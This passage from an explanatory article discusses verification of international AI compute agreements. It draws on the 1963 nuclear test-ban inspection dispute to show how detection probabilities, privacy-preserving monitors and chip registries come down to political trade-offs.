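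A monitor also has reason to prefer channels that expose less about the inspected side. Daley recommends methods that reveal only the answer to the compliance question and let the inspected side check what the monitor collected and kept. For example, a signed reply to a location check can rule out a country without identifying the building. MIRI's sealed computers are meant to limit disclosure in the same way for checks on training and inference. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system can reduce them against a hostile state.

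Baker and colleagues propose further safeguards for taps and sensors. Both sides would use the same simple, published design for the devices, scan them and take apart a random sample. The inspected side would also limit how much data each device could send. Several parties would have to approve the use of any mechanism that can stop chips from working. These safeguards mainly protect companies and states from one another. Citizens also need protection from their own governments, because corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, as Ansari notes.

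### Three inspections or seven

Even if a monitor protects secrets and closes its worst gaps, some violations could still go undetected. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they discussed inspecting suspicious sites. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

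To illustrate the difference between three and seven inspections, suppose seismometers recorded 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose at random which to investigate. Three inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven a 35 per cent chance. If five of the 20 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 60 per cent with three inspections and 92 per cent with seven.

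Scientists could help estimate how many tremors would be suspicious and how many tests a violator would need. They could not say whether a 60 per cent chance was enough, because that depended on how much harm each government thought an undetected test would do and how much spying it would tolerate in return for more inspections. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

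The two sides never closed the gap, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

Both sides of the debate also used technical uncertainty to support their arguments. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, with some critics presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement can't work.

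Joint testing can make those arguments harder to exploit. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley recommends much shorter testing cycles for AI. In each cycle, the parties would agree in advance on the kinds of evasion to test, have independent teams repeat the work, and publish the range of uncertainty.

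The parties would still have to decide how large an undeclared run they need to detect, how likely detection must be and how soon it must come. In the hypothetical example above, two governments that would accept a 40 per cent chance of catching a state that chose its safest route could stop after pooling rental records and installing sensors. If they insisted on 60 per cent, they would also need the chip registry, which would cost another $30 million and require them to tell each other where their chips are.
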